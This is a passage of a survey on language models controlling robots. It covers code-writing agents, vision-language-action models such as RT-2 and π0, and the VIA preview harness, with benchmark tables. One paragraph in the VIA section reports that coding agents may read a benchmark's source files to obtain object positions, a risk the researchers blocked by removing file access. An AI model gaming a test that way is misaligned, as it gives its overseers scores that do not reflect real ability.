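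At the easiest level, the model gets high-level functions and exact object positions from the simulator. At the second level, the positions come from camera images. The third level replaces the high-level functions with their components, separate calls for finding an object in the image, planning a grasp, solving the inverse kinematics and moving the joints. The hardest level also removes the usage examples from the documentation. Average success fell at every step, only partly because some programs failed to run. Even the hardest level still relies on a great deal of engineering, since the model does not have to detect objects or calculate joint angles itself.

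Seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions and averaged 88.5 percent. No model matched them at the hardest level. The comparison favors the researchers because they could test and debug their programs first, while each model had a single attempt.

Success rose considerably when a model could read its program's printed output and error messages and then write another program. Giving the model camera images directly made results worse, but giving it a second model's written description of what had changed in the scene made them better. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better with the low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with the high-level ones. Some of the value of the hand-built functions therefore came from preventing mistakes that the model could also correct with feedback and another attempt.

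Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, which supplements the feedback with a library of nine helper functions extracted from the models' own successful programs. It also generates several candidate programs per turn, which a model combines. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

On LIBERO-PRO, a harder benchmark that changes familiar scenes and instructions, the code-writing agent CaP-Agent0 succeeded 12 to 26 percent of the time. The VLA π0.5 did somewhat better on average when objects had swapped places. When the instruction named a different object, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14 to 18 percent of the time, and π0.5 at most 1 percent.

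### Deciding after every motion

Once a program in the style of Code as Policies starts, it makes all decisions until it ends. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead returns control to the model after each complete motion. A programming agent, Claude Fable 5.1, writes and tests the robot's tools, which the researchers then freeze. During a task, another model looks at the camera images, chooses a tool and picks the points in the image where the tool should act. A pick-and-place tool, for example, approaches, grasps, carries, releases and retreats without further input from the model. The model then looks at the result and chooses again.

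The researchers tested four models on five tasks from the simulation benchmark RoboDojo: pouring liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping blocks and stacking blocks. Each model attempted five layouts per task, which made 100 episodes for each way of controlling the robot. The models succeeded in 53 episodes with the tools and in 18 when they specified each fingertip target themselves. Much of the gap comes from block swapping, where they succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes with the tools and in none without them. The tools for that task included a procedure that already contained part of the solution. Excluding block swapping, the models still did clearly better with the tools, succeeding in 34 of 80 episodes compared with 18.

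In a second comparison, two of the models also wrote complete programs in advance, using the same tools. Those programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes, while the same models succeeded in 28 of 50 when they decided what to do after every motion. Looking again after each motion lets a model respond to situations it did not anticipate, which a program written in advance cannot do.

On a real two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra used such tools to serve hot dogs and to pour blocks, succeeding in all ten trials of each. It folded clothes in eight of ten trials and tossed all six blocks into a bowl in seven of ten. In simulation, three of the four models also finished 1.3 to 1.5 times faster with tools than under direct control. These times exclude the time spent writing the tools, which might cancel the saving for a task the robot does only a few times. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) also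 examines what a model can reuse. In that paper, GPT-6 Astra writes programs for a low-level robot interface using information about the robot's body and records of earlier attempts, and the paper links the time savings to the use of both sources.

A language model can also direct a whole humanoid this way. In a common three-layer design, a vision-language model interprets the request, a VLA turns its plan into commands, and a fast controller moves the body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, removes the VLA and lets the vision-language model call skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system stores selected camera views with their locations so that the robot can return to things it no longer sees, and it reports the outcome of each skill so that the model can change its plan.

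In a kitchen new to the system, GPT-6 Astra directed a Unitree G1 humanoid to gather coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw away spoiled cartons. In another demonstration, a user asked for forgotten medicine that was out of view, and the robot fetched it from a drawer. Neither task required training data from that kitchen. The two demonstrations show that the design can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, points out that the video is heavily sped up and that the robot never rummages for things the way people do when they tidy.

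### Prepared code against direct control

An October 2026 experiment by Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes three ways of using GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot with the same motor controller underneath. There were two tests, each with 20 fixed scenes. In the simpler test, the robot had to put a single object into a single container. In the harder one, it had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two.

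| How GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot | Simpler test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a classical control program in advance | 60% (12 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| Selected predefined motions from text descriptions | 25% (5 of 20) | – |
| Direct control | – | 90% (18 of 20) |

The gap on the harder test is too large to be chance, since 18 of 20 fits a true rate of 70 to 97 percent and 6 of 20 fits 15 to 52 percent. The written program was good at identifying the requested object but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because its author, a language model, had to foresee each case. The model wrote it in a couple of evenings, while such work used to take several engineers months. Direct control cost about $5 per episode and required adjustments for the model's latency.

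Experiments by Toloka and by Ge and colleagues produced similar results for programs written in advance, which succeeded in 30 percent of the harder scenes in one and 24 percent of episodes in the other. Under direct control, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 90 percent in Toloka's experiment but only 16 percent in Ge and colleagues'. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Toloka's robot only had to pick things up and put them down, while Ge and colleagues' tasks included pouring and folding, with a limit on the number of commands. In Ge and colleagues' block-stacking task, the closest match to Toloka's test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded under direct control in three of five episodes. Direct control therefore seems to suit simple pick-and-place work, which is relevant to VIA and other systems that give the model no prepared skills.

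### Whether the functions or the model set the limit

Some failures clearly come from the hand-built functions. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, the language model planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because the drawer skills failed. Ge and colleagues' first pick-and-place tool rejected every point on a shirt because it treated the shirt as a large rigid object, so no model could have folded clothes with it.

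A more direct test of the claim is to keep the functions fixed and change who makes the decisions. A person who operated Ge and colleagues' tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 simulated episodes, compared with 15 of 25 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In clothes folding, the person succeeded in four of five episodes and the four models together in 3 of 20. The tools were therefore good enough for folding, but the models could not reliably choose the right points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 usually failed on the first pinch, when they chose the very tip of the sleeve and the fingers closed on nothing.

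Fu and colleagues provide a similar comparison on a real arm. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to further train a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and left the robot's functions unchanged. The model went from stacking one cube on another in 3 of 25 attempts to doing so in 19, while a program written by people succeeded in 21. Before training, the model sometimes moved the gripper to the target and opened it without having picked anything up. A frontier model would seldom make that mistake, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about the strongest models, but the functions were clearly not what had limited this one.

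The claim therefore fits a fixed list of skills like SayCan's much better than it fits the newer systems, where the model's choices are often the weaker part. People also no longer write all the functions. The programming agent revised the pick-and-place tool seven times, with plain-language guidance from a researcher, until the tool could pinch fabric and carry it with both arms. A humanoid benchmark announced in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this ability. Each model practices a task five times in simulation, then attempts it in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code.

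Precise contact is harder to fix by rewriting code. Ge and colleagues' robot accepts target positions and cannot regulate force, so neither a better tool nor a better model could make it press gently. Fu and colleagues also found programs unreliable at insertion and pouring, which need continuous correction. They suggest leaving those motions to a VLA and using the code-writing agent to plan the task and recover from failures.

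## Vision-language models retrained to output robot actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps computing new movements from fresh camera images, so it can make the continuous corrections that a program written in advance handles badly. To turn a vision-language model into a VLA, researchers have to adapt a model built to produce words so that it produces movements, and keep the robot training from destroying what the model learned from the web.

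### Movements written as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, turned movements into text. At each step, their model outputs eight whole numbers. The first is a command for ending the task, three give the displacement of the end effector, three give its rotation, and the last sets the gripper. To turn a continuous quantity *a* into a whole number, the system divides its range into 256 equal bins, numbered from 0:

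$$k = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} \right\rfloor$$

In one of the examples, the user is hungry, the plan is to pick up a chocolate bar, and the action is `1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255`. Software turns the numbers back into a movement, for instance by taking the middle of each bin. Suppose that each displacement can range from −10 to 10 cm and each rotation from −90 to 90 degrees. The string then means:

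| Number | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End-of-task command | – |
| 128 | Displacement along x | 0.04 cm |
| 124 | Displacement along y | −0.27 cm |
| 136 | Displacement along z | 0.66 cm |
| 121 | Rotation about x | −4.6° |
| 158 | Rotation about y | 21.4° |
| 111 | Rotation about z | −11.6° |
| 255 | Gripper | end of its range |

The hand moves less than a centimeter and tilts noticeably. With these ranges, rounding to the middle of a bin changes each displacement by at most 0.4 mm, far less than the 5–8 mm error of the cheap arms that Zhao and colleagues used.

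The model also needs a token for each bin. PaLI-X, one of the two vision-language models that Brohan and colleagues retrained, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, PaLM-E, they overwrote the 256 tokens that the model used least. They then turned each robot recording into a set of questions and answers. Each question contains a camera image and asks what the robot should do, and each answer is a string of numbers. Because the models already used this format, Brohan and colleagues added no new parts and could train on the recordings together with the original web data, which is called co-training. Robot recordings made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

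The recordings came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. RT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, learned from the same robot data but did not start from a pretrained vision-language model, so it is a baseline for measuring the value of web knowledge.

| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | RT-2, from PaLI-X | RT-2, from PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the robot data | 92 | 91 | 93 |
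| Unseen objects, backgrounds and environments | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions that require other knowledge | 17 | 60 | 40 |

The instructions in the last row included moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift and moving a banana near the sum of two plus one. The robot recordings contained nothing about who Taylor Swift is. RT-2's size alone does not explain the gains, because a 5-billion-parameter version without web pretraining succeeded in only 9 percent of the tests with unseen objects and surroundings. The same model reached 42 percent when it was pretrained on web data and then trained only on robot data. The PaLM-E results should be read with a little caution, because that model's pretraining included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without the movements.

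RT-2 did not learn new motions from web knowledge. It did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding, and when it pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the table. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions a second on a cluster of cloud processors.

### Generating a chunk of actions from noise

RT-2 plans one step at a time and outputs its numbers one by one. Generating one second of motion this way at 50 Hz would take 900 numbers for a robot with 18 values to control. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) generates the whole second at once. The researchers started with PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, partly because a small model is easier to run in real time. They added an "action expert", an initially untrained network with 300 million parameters. PaliGemma processes the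 camera images and the instruction. The action expert processes the joint angles and the actions, using PaliGemma's intermediate results.

The action expert learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible action chunk in small steps. For each training example, the system takes a recorded chunk *A*, draws random noise *ε* of the same shape, and mixes them in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

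$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The network receives the mixture and the observation *o*, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk. The training objective is to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions. That rule starts from pure noise and takes ten steps of size *δ* = 0.1:

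$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

For example, if a chunk is a single number, the recorded action is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, then the mixture at *τ* = 0.3 is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.0. When the robot later faces the same situation and starts from −0.4, ten steps of 0.1 × 1.0 bring the value to 0.6. In practice, the network's input does not specify which recorded action to reach, so its prediction changes from step to step as the chunk becomes less noisy.

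Flow matching helps when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose that in half the recordings people steered the gripper around the left side of a cup, and in the other half around the right. A network trained to predict the average movement would steer straight into the cup. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left-hand route and some to the right-hand one.

On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 46 milliseconds to process three images and the instruction, and another 27 milliseconds for all ten steps. The steps are fast because the system computes the backbone's results once and reuses them. Robots that run at 50 Hz carry out 25 of the 50 actions before π0 computes a new chunk, so they move open-loop for half a second. Black and colleagues tried averaging overlapping chunks, as Zhao and colleagues had done, but this made performance worse.

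π0 first trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot setups, plus open datasets, and then on smaller sets of carefully selected demonstrations. The large, uneven collection contains mistakes and recoveries, while the selected demonstrations show a fluent way to do the job. After both stages, π0 earned more than half of the possible points on every one of a set of difficult tasks, including folding laundry from a bin, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. The scores average ten trials and include partial credit, so they are not success rates.

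Black and colleagues trained several systems on a new task, putting a plastic container in a microwave. With five hours of demonstrations, π0 did about as well as the older methods, but with one hour it did significantly better.

### Mixed data and unfamiliar homes

Recording robots in every possible kitchen would be impractical. To train the next model, *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6 percent of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including fixed robot arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and web images with captions or questions. They also labeled the steps in longer robot recordings by hand. In the second phase, they added examples in which a person talked the robot through a chore, one command at a time.

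During the first phase, the model learns to output actions as tokens, much as RT-2 did but in a compressed form, because training is faster that way. The second phase adds an action expert and flow matching, because generating movements is faster that way. When a user asks the finished robot to put the dishes in the sink, π0.5 first writes a subtask such as "pick up the cup" and then generates actions for it. With *ℓ* as the request, *ℓ̂* as the subtask and *a* as the action chunk, the model computes

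$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

SayCan divided the work similarly, but π0.5 does both parts with one model and has no fixed list of skills. It sends target poses directly to simple motor controllers, without a motion planner or collision detection.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of the chores took two to five minutes, and the model consistently made good progress on them. The team measured progress as roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores about 50 percent.

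In more controlled tests in mock homes, performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. With all 104, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes themselves. Even a model trained on the test homes did significantly worse without the other data sources.

The robot did worse on the chores when trained without data from other robots. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the robot got worse at picking out objects from unfamiliar categories when someone named them. This fits the pattern in RT-2, where web knowledge helped the robot choose the right object but did not teach it new motions.

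### Newer models

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, has since released several successors. π\*0.6, from November 2025, also learns from the robot's own experience through reinforcement learning, which the company uses to raise the model's success rate and speed. *π0.7* (2026) describes the company's latest named model, released in April. π0.7 matches versions fine-tuned for single tasks on a wide range of dexterous work, and it can combine skills from different tasks to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. It also folded laundry on a robot for which there was no laundry-folding data. Physical Intelligence calls these results the "first signs" of such recombination.

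Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune the company's models and run them over a network. One customer's wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another customer's robot smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly, after four days of work with the service. The company selected these examples and gives no success rates for them. Users still have to collect demonstrations, test the model and use its failures to decide what to record next, so even the newest models usually need some data for each new job.

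Two models first released in 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, also combine a vision-language model with training on robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) moved further from robot data by pretraining DYNA-2, a world action model, on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, about a hundred times as many hours as π0's robot recordings. The company also announced a scaling law, in which performance improves predictably as the amount of human data grows.

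### Which kinds of added data help

π0.5 mixed many kinds of data at once, and comparing mixtures takes more trials than most laboratories can run. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. All the policies had a backbone of about 3 billion parameters and learned from the same 523 hours of recordings from the target robots. The researchers then varied what else went into the training, and whether it went into the first phase, the second or both.

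| Added data | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|
| Images with questions and answers | Helped, most when used in both phases |
| Written descriptions of the robot's movements | Helped, in the first phase |
| Recordings from other types of robot | Helped, mainly in the first phase |
| Videos of people with written descriptions | Helped, most when used in both phases |
| Videos of people converted into motion codes | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
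| Robot actions converted into tokens | No significant benefit |

The additions helped with new tasks, altered lighting and backgrounds, and unfamiliar wording or objects. None significantly changed performance on tasks already in the robot data.

The best policy combined everything that helped. It succeeded in 72.6 percent of trials on new simulated tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as an improvement of 36.4 percent over training on the target robots' data alone. The baseline success rate was therefore about 53 percent if the improvement is relative, or about 36 percent if it is in percentage points. On real pick-and-place instructions, the best policy completed 69.4 percent of the task on average, an improvement of 45.3 percent by the same measure.

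Co-training also seems to have improved the precision of the robots' movements, not just their choice of object. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the best policy on three long tasks, such as packing a bag and pouring ingredients into soup, with 200 demonstrations of each. It completed 90.2 percent of the work on average, 22.8 percent more than a policy pretrained only on the target robots' data. The weaker policies failed mostly because their movements were imprecise, for example when lining up a cap with a bottle. However, the best policy had also trained on 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots, so the improvement may not have come from the pictures and text.

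The first training phase of π0.5 relies on compressed action tokens, but in Lin and colleagues' study, tokens of the same type reduced performance on new tasks. The reduction was smaller when the tokens came from a larger and more varied set of robot data, so they may still be worthwhile at π0.5's scale.

### Losing general knowledge during robot training

Training a network on new data changes the parameters that store what it learned before, and narrow training can overwrite much of that knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured it by giving VLAs standard tests of image understanding. The vision-language model Prismatic scores 42.5 on questions about text in photographs and 54.6 on questions about diagrams, while OpenVLA, a robot model built on Prismatic, scores zero on both.

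These zeros probably exaggerate the loss. A model that has learned to answer everything with a movement will fail a written test even if it can still recognize what is in the picture. Although its training included web data, π0.5 also did badly, scoring 10 on the test of reading text in photographs. Hancock and colleagues did not test π0.5's original backbone, so they cannot say how much of its low score came from robot training.

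Their remedy has two parts. The first is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *W* is one of the model's original matrices, and *B* and *A* are much narrower. If *W* has 4,000 rows and columns and the narrow matrices have a width of 16, the correction contains 128,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in *W*. A correction this small works well only if the new task is close to something the model can already do. The second part therefore brings the task closer to language by having the model describe its movements in ordinary words and numbers, such as moving forward by 4.2 centimeters. Even before robot training, the vision-language model Gemma 3 assigned much higher probabilities to movements in this form than to strings of rarely used tokens.

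Hancock and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 relabel existing robot recordings in this style, then trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on them using low-rank adaptation, which learns a small correction to the model's weights. The model's score for text in photographs fell only from 68.9 to 64.9, and its score for diagrams from 78.5 to 74.0. A version trained the same way, but with rarely used tokens for the digits, kept about as much knowledge, so low-rank adaptation was mainly what limited the loss.

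Describing movements in words helped in a test where the robot had to pick up whichever item was above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who does not appear in the robot data. The version that used words succeeded in 60 percent of 30 trials and the version with special tokens in 30 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. A model can apparently keep its knowledge but fail to use it when choosing a movement. On simple tasks from the training data, such as picking up a carrot, OpenVLA still performed best, probably because it had trained on much more robot data.

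The remedy makes the robot much slower and less dexterous. Generating actions took a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle, more than 80 times as long as with π0. The robot could move its gripper in any direction but not rotate it, and a separate model had to check whether each step had succeeded. These limits are acceptable for lifting carrots in a toy kitchen, but not for inserting a peg.

Other ways to protect the backbone take less compute. Some researchers freeze it and train only the part that produces actions, although this limits how far the model can adapt to robot control. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes repairing a finished VLA by merging its parameters with those of the original vision-language model, which requires no further training. Co-training remains the best-tested option, since Lin and colleagues also found that it preserved the backbone's image and language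 abilities, while training on robot data alone eroded them.

### How far VLAs support the Bitter Lesson

The method is general in Sutton's sense. The same training procedure covers shirts, eggs and cardboard boxes, and nobody writes an object model or a grasp rule for any of them. In Brohan and colleagues' tests of RT-2 with co-training, the success rate with unseen objects and surroundings also rose with model size, from 44 percent at 5 billion parameters to 63 percent at 55 billion. Lin and colleagues conclude that progress in robot policies depends on progress in general vision-language models, which is close to Hausman's version of the Bitter Lesson.

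The evidence is weaker for movements. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, matched the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 on familiar tasks. Most of the motions in these models come from people who steered robots by hand, and people also labeled the subtasks and chose the proportions of the training mixture. This work applies more widely than a rule for gripping cup handles, because one set of recordings can serve many tasks and even several types of robot. But it is still human effort directed at robots, and the amount needed grows with the number of skills, while computing power gets cheaper. DYNA-2 is based on the expectation that ordinary video can replace much of this effort. Lin and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because motion codes extracted from video stopped helping once there was plenty of robot data.

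VLAs have also become smaller since 2023. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, about a seventeenth as many as the largest RT-2, because a policy that controls a robot directly has to run fast. So these models show that web knowledge helps even in a small backbone, mostly with recognizing objects and understanding instructions, but they do not show what the strongest general models could do with the same robot data. Frontier models with no robot training have since outscored VLAs on several manipulation benchmarks, which suggests that the small backbones lacked much useful knowledge. VLAs are still far faster, and π0 computes a full second of motion in 73 milliseconds.

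## A general AI agent that moves a robot with no robot training

A frontier model can move a robot without any robot data if the harness turns robot control into something the model already does well. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns it into using a computer program. The Stanford team used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that let a general model call tools repeatedly, look at the results and decide what to do next. These agents can already use ordinary programs by taking screenshots and clicking, and the team gave them a program for posing a robot gripper. The team did not retrain the models or supply ready-made skills such as "open the drawer".

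### One round of the drawer task

Two small panels show images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. The main panel shows a point cloud, a 3D picture that the program builds from depth measurements and the agent can rotate. The agent can move a blue virtual gripper within this picture any number of times, and the robot stays still until the agent calls a separate command. That command sends a waypoint, which specifies a target pose and whether the fingers are open or closed.

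In an example of one round from Hu and colleagues, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. The agent has already turned the view toward the drawers. It has the program draw three rings around the virtual gripper, one for each axis of rotation, with arrows marking the positive direction. It chooses a ring and an angle, rotates the virtual gripper and gets an updated picture. Then it clicks on the drawer, and the virtual gripper jumps to 7 cm short of that point along the direction of the fingers. The agent checks the picture again and executes the waypoint. A simple controller moves the robot's own gripper to the target by interpolating between the two poses, and the agent receives new images.

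The rotation comes before the click because the click keeps the gripper's orientation. If the fingers still pointed straight down, the virtual gripper would end up 7 cm above the handle. With the fingers pointing toward the drawer, it ends up 7 cm in front of the handle, so a short forward move reaches it.

Opening the drawer takes more than one round, because the gripper still has to reach the handle, close and pull. The agent can preview each of these moves in the same way. GPT-6 Astra needed 19 tool calls on average to open the drawer, including those for looking and adjusting. Without the preview, a model finds out that a target was wrong only after the robot has moved there and possibly knocked something over.

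### Six tasks and six models

In simulation, a Franka arm had to turn a stove knob, open a drawer, put a bowl on the center of a plate and fit a square nut over a square peg. It also had to arrange seven colored blocks as a rainbow and build a T from three blocks. Hu and colleagues ran each of six models on ten starting positions per task, or 60 episodes per model. An episode could last up to an hour, or two for the rainbow, and the agents kept no memory between episodes.

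The agents also had no internet search or file access. Hu and colleagues found that agents may otherwise try to read the benchmark's source files to get the exact positions of objects. An agent that succeeded could score well without looking at the scene, and its score would not predict how well it would work in a real kitchen, where no file lists the cup's coordinates. Coding agents routinely read files, so the same precaution matters in any simulated test that uses them.

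The scoring is also generous because the simulator signals success and ends the episode as soon as a waypoint achieves the goal. An agent can therefore keep trying until it gets that signal, and it never has to judge whether the bowl is close enough to the center of the plate.

| Model | All six tasks | T of three blocks | All six tasks, without the virtual gripper | Cost per successful episode |
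|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 0% | – | $5.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 10% | 7% | $11.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85% | 40% | 23% | $16.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38% | 10% | 7% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 30% | 25% | $2.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 93% | $3.20 |

The T separated the models most clearly. One blue block lies at the bottom, and two green blocks of the same size have to rest on it side by side. If the blocks are cubes of width *s*, the center of gravity of each green block lies exactly above the edge of the blue one, so the smallest error tips it off. All the agents worked out that they should first turn the blue block by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach further out, which leaves a margin of

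$$s\left(\frac{\sqrt 2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.21\,s$$

For a cube 4 cm wide, that is about 8 mm, roughly the placement error that Hu and colleagues say the task tolerates. The weaker models had the right plan but put the green blocks in slightly the wrong place.

Planning was less of a problem. In the rainbow task, the agents estimated every block's position before moving anything and put red on the left or right depending on which order took fewer moves. Sol, Fable and Astra solved it every time.

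Hu and colleagues also wrote detailed instructions, with example waypoints, for five of the tasks. With these instructions, success rose from 62 to 76 percent for Opus and from 68 to 74 percent for Sol, but with 50 episodes per condition, chance could explain both gains. Sol did slightly worse on the stove and drawer tasks, and in the drawer task it sometimes opened the wrong drawer.

Astra's successful episodes cost between $1.00 for the stove and $7.60 for the rainbow, while Fable's successful rainbow episodes cost $36.10 each. Astra also used fewer tool calls, averaging 51 to Fable's 72 and Sonnet's 146. These figures exclude failed episodes, in which agents often keep trying until time runs out, so a weak model's cost per completed task is higher than the table shows.

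### Removing the virtual gripper

To measure what the preview contributes, Hu and colleagues gave five of the models the same images and controller but no virtual gripper, so each command moved the robot immediately. Four models almost never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in 56 of 60 episodes, including all ten attempts at the T. With the virtual gripper, Astra succeeded in all 60, a difference that chance could explain.

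By the Bitter Lesson argument, the loss from removing a hand-built part should shrink as models improve. It fell from 48 percentage points for Sol to 7 for Astra, but in the other comparisons the better model lost more. Sol lost 48 points to Terra's 32, and Fable lost 62 to Opus's 58. Apparently, a weak model can't make full use of a good tool, a better one depends on it heavily, and Astra hardly needed it on these tasks. Astra also had little room to gain, since it was already at 93 percent. Harder tasks would show whether a preview still helps a model that strong.

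Astra succeeded in only 16 percent of episodes on Ge and colleagues' harder tasks under direct control, which is a reason for caution here. Hu and colleagues' simulated tasks involve only rigid objects, and taking an hour to open a drawer is slow.

### Trials in a real room

Hu and colleagues then ran Astra on a Stretch 4, a commercial robot with a wheeled base, a telescoping arm and a two-fingered gripper. The robot's head-mounted sensor measures depth only at scattered points, too few for a useful point cloud, so the program drew the virtual gripper in red over ordinary camera images. The agent could also preview movements of the base.

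The robot had to turn on a lamp by its chain, move a toy lion from a shelf into a drawer, fold a towel, wipe a mark off a table and open a basket. It started each episode from a random position and succeeded in 24 of 25, which is consistent with a true success rate of 80 to 99 percent. In the one failure, it reached too far and gripped the lamp's stem instead of the chain. Both are silver, so the model may have confused them.

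Some of the behavior would have been laborious to program. The lion and the drawer were too far apart to appear in one view, so the agent had to remember where each was. The arm blocked the camera while wiping, so the agent moved it aside after a few strokes to see whether the table was clean. In one episode, holding the wipe did not work well, so the agent dropped it on the table and pushed it around with closed fingers. When the basket's lid slipped out of the gripper, the agent tried again.

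These trials tested only Astra, always with the virtual gripper, so it is unclear whether the preview matters more on a real robot, where depth measurements are noisy. It might, because the agent can check a pose against the image and ignore a doubtful depth reading.

Hu and colleagues call the system slow and expensive, and they limit their claims to quasi-static tasks, so it could not catch a ball, for example. They leave collision avoidance and hands more complex than a two-fingered gripper to future work. For now, they see uses in assembly jobs where reliability matters more than speed, in putting objects back between training runs, and in recording demonstrations for faster policies.

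### Painting a bridge and fitting a puzzle piece

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The benchmark tables in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), cover computer use, coding, science, cybersecurity and other subjects, but include no robot tests. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the demonstration that drew attention, in which Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model a robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to paint. The arm costs about $150, according to the Chinese technology report *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026). The model chose where to start and tracked its progress through a camera.

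The first painting had wobbly lines, and the later ones showed the towers and cables more and more clearly. Williams counts five attempts. 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, counts four, and says the model reviewed the recording of each one and adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes. Only the first attempt was strictly zero-shot, because the model could learn from its earlier attempts after that. The quick improvement is interesting, but painting is a weak test of precision, because a brush stroke 5 mm out of place still looks like part of a bridge.

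Other people posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers and solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Codex, and Astra repeated the task with a robot arm on the first try. Such videos show that Astra can do these tasks, but they are poor evidence of how often it works, because people tend to post their successes.

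Robocurve's trials on a pair of real arms do include the failures. According to 机器之心, the model received three camera views and the state of the arms before every move, then output a target pose and gripper state for each arm. Inverse kinematics converted the poses into joint angles. The setup had no virtual gripper, so it resembles the stripped-down version of VIA.

| Robocurve task | GPT-6 Astra | Range of true rates |
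|---|---|---|
| Put a red block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

Claude Fable 5.1 put the block in the bowl in only 8 of 20 attempts. It also cost more, at $2.12 per run compared with $0.94 for Astra (Blanco, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Robots*).

With the puzzle, Astra often found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the right slot, but could not get it in. An error of a centimeter hardly matters when placing a block in a bowl, because the bowl is much wider than the block, but a puzzle piece has to line up closely and then slide in against resistance.

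These failures contrast with Astra's perfect score at fitting a nut over a peg in VIA, but that task was simulated, with perfect depth measurements and an arm without the wear and play of a real one. Robocurve's arms also lacked the preview. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive, but running the puzzle with a virtual gripper would be an easy way to find out.

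### Harder tests and OpenAI's response

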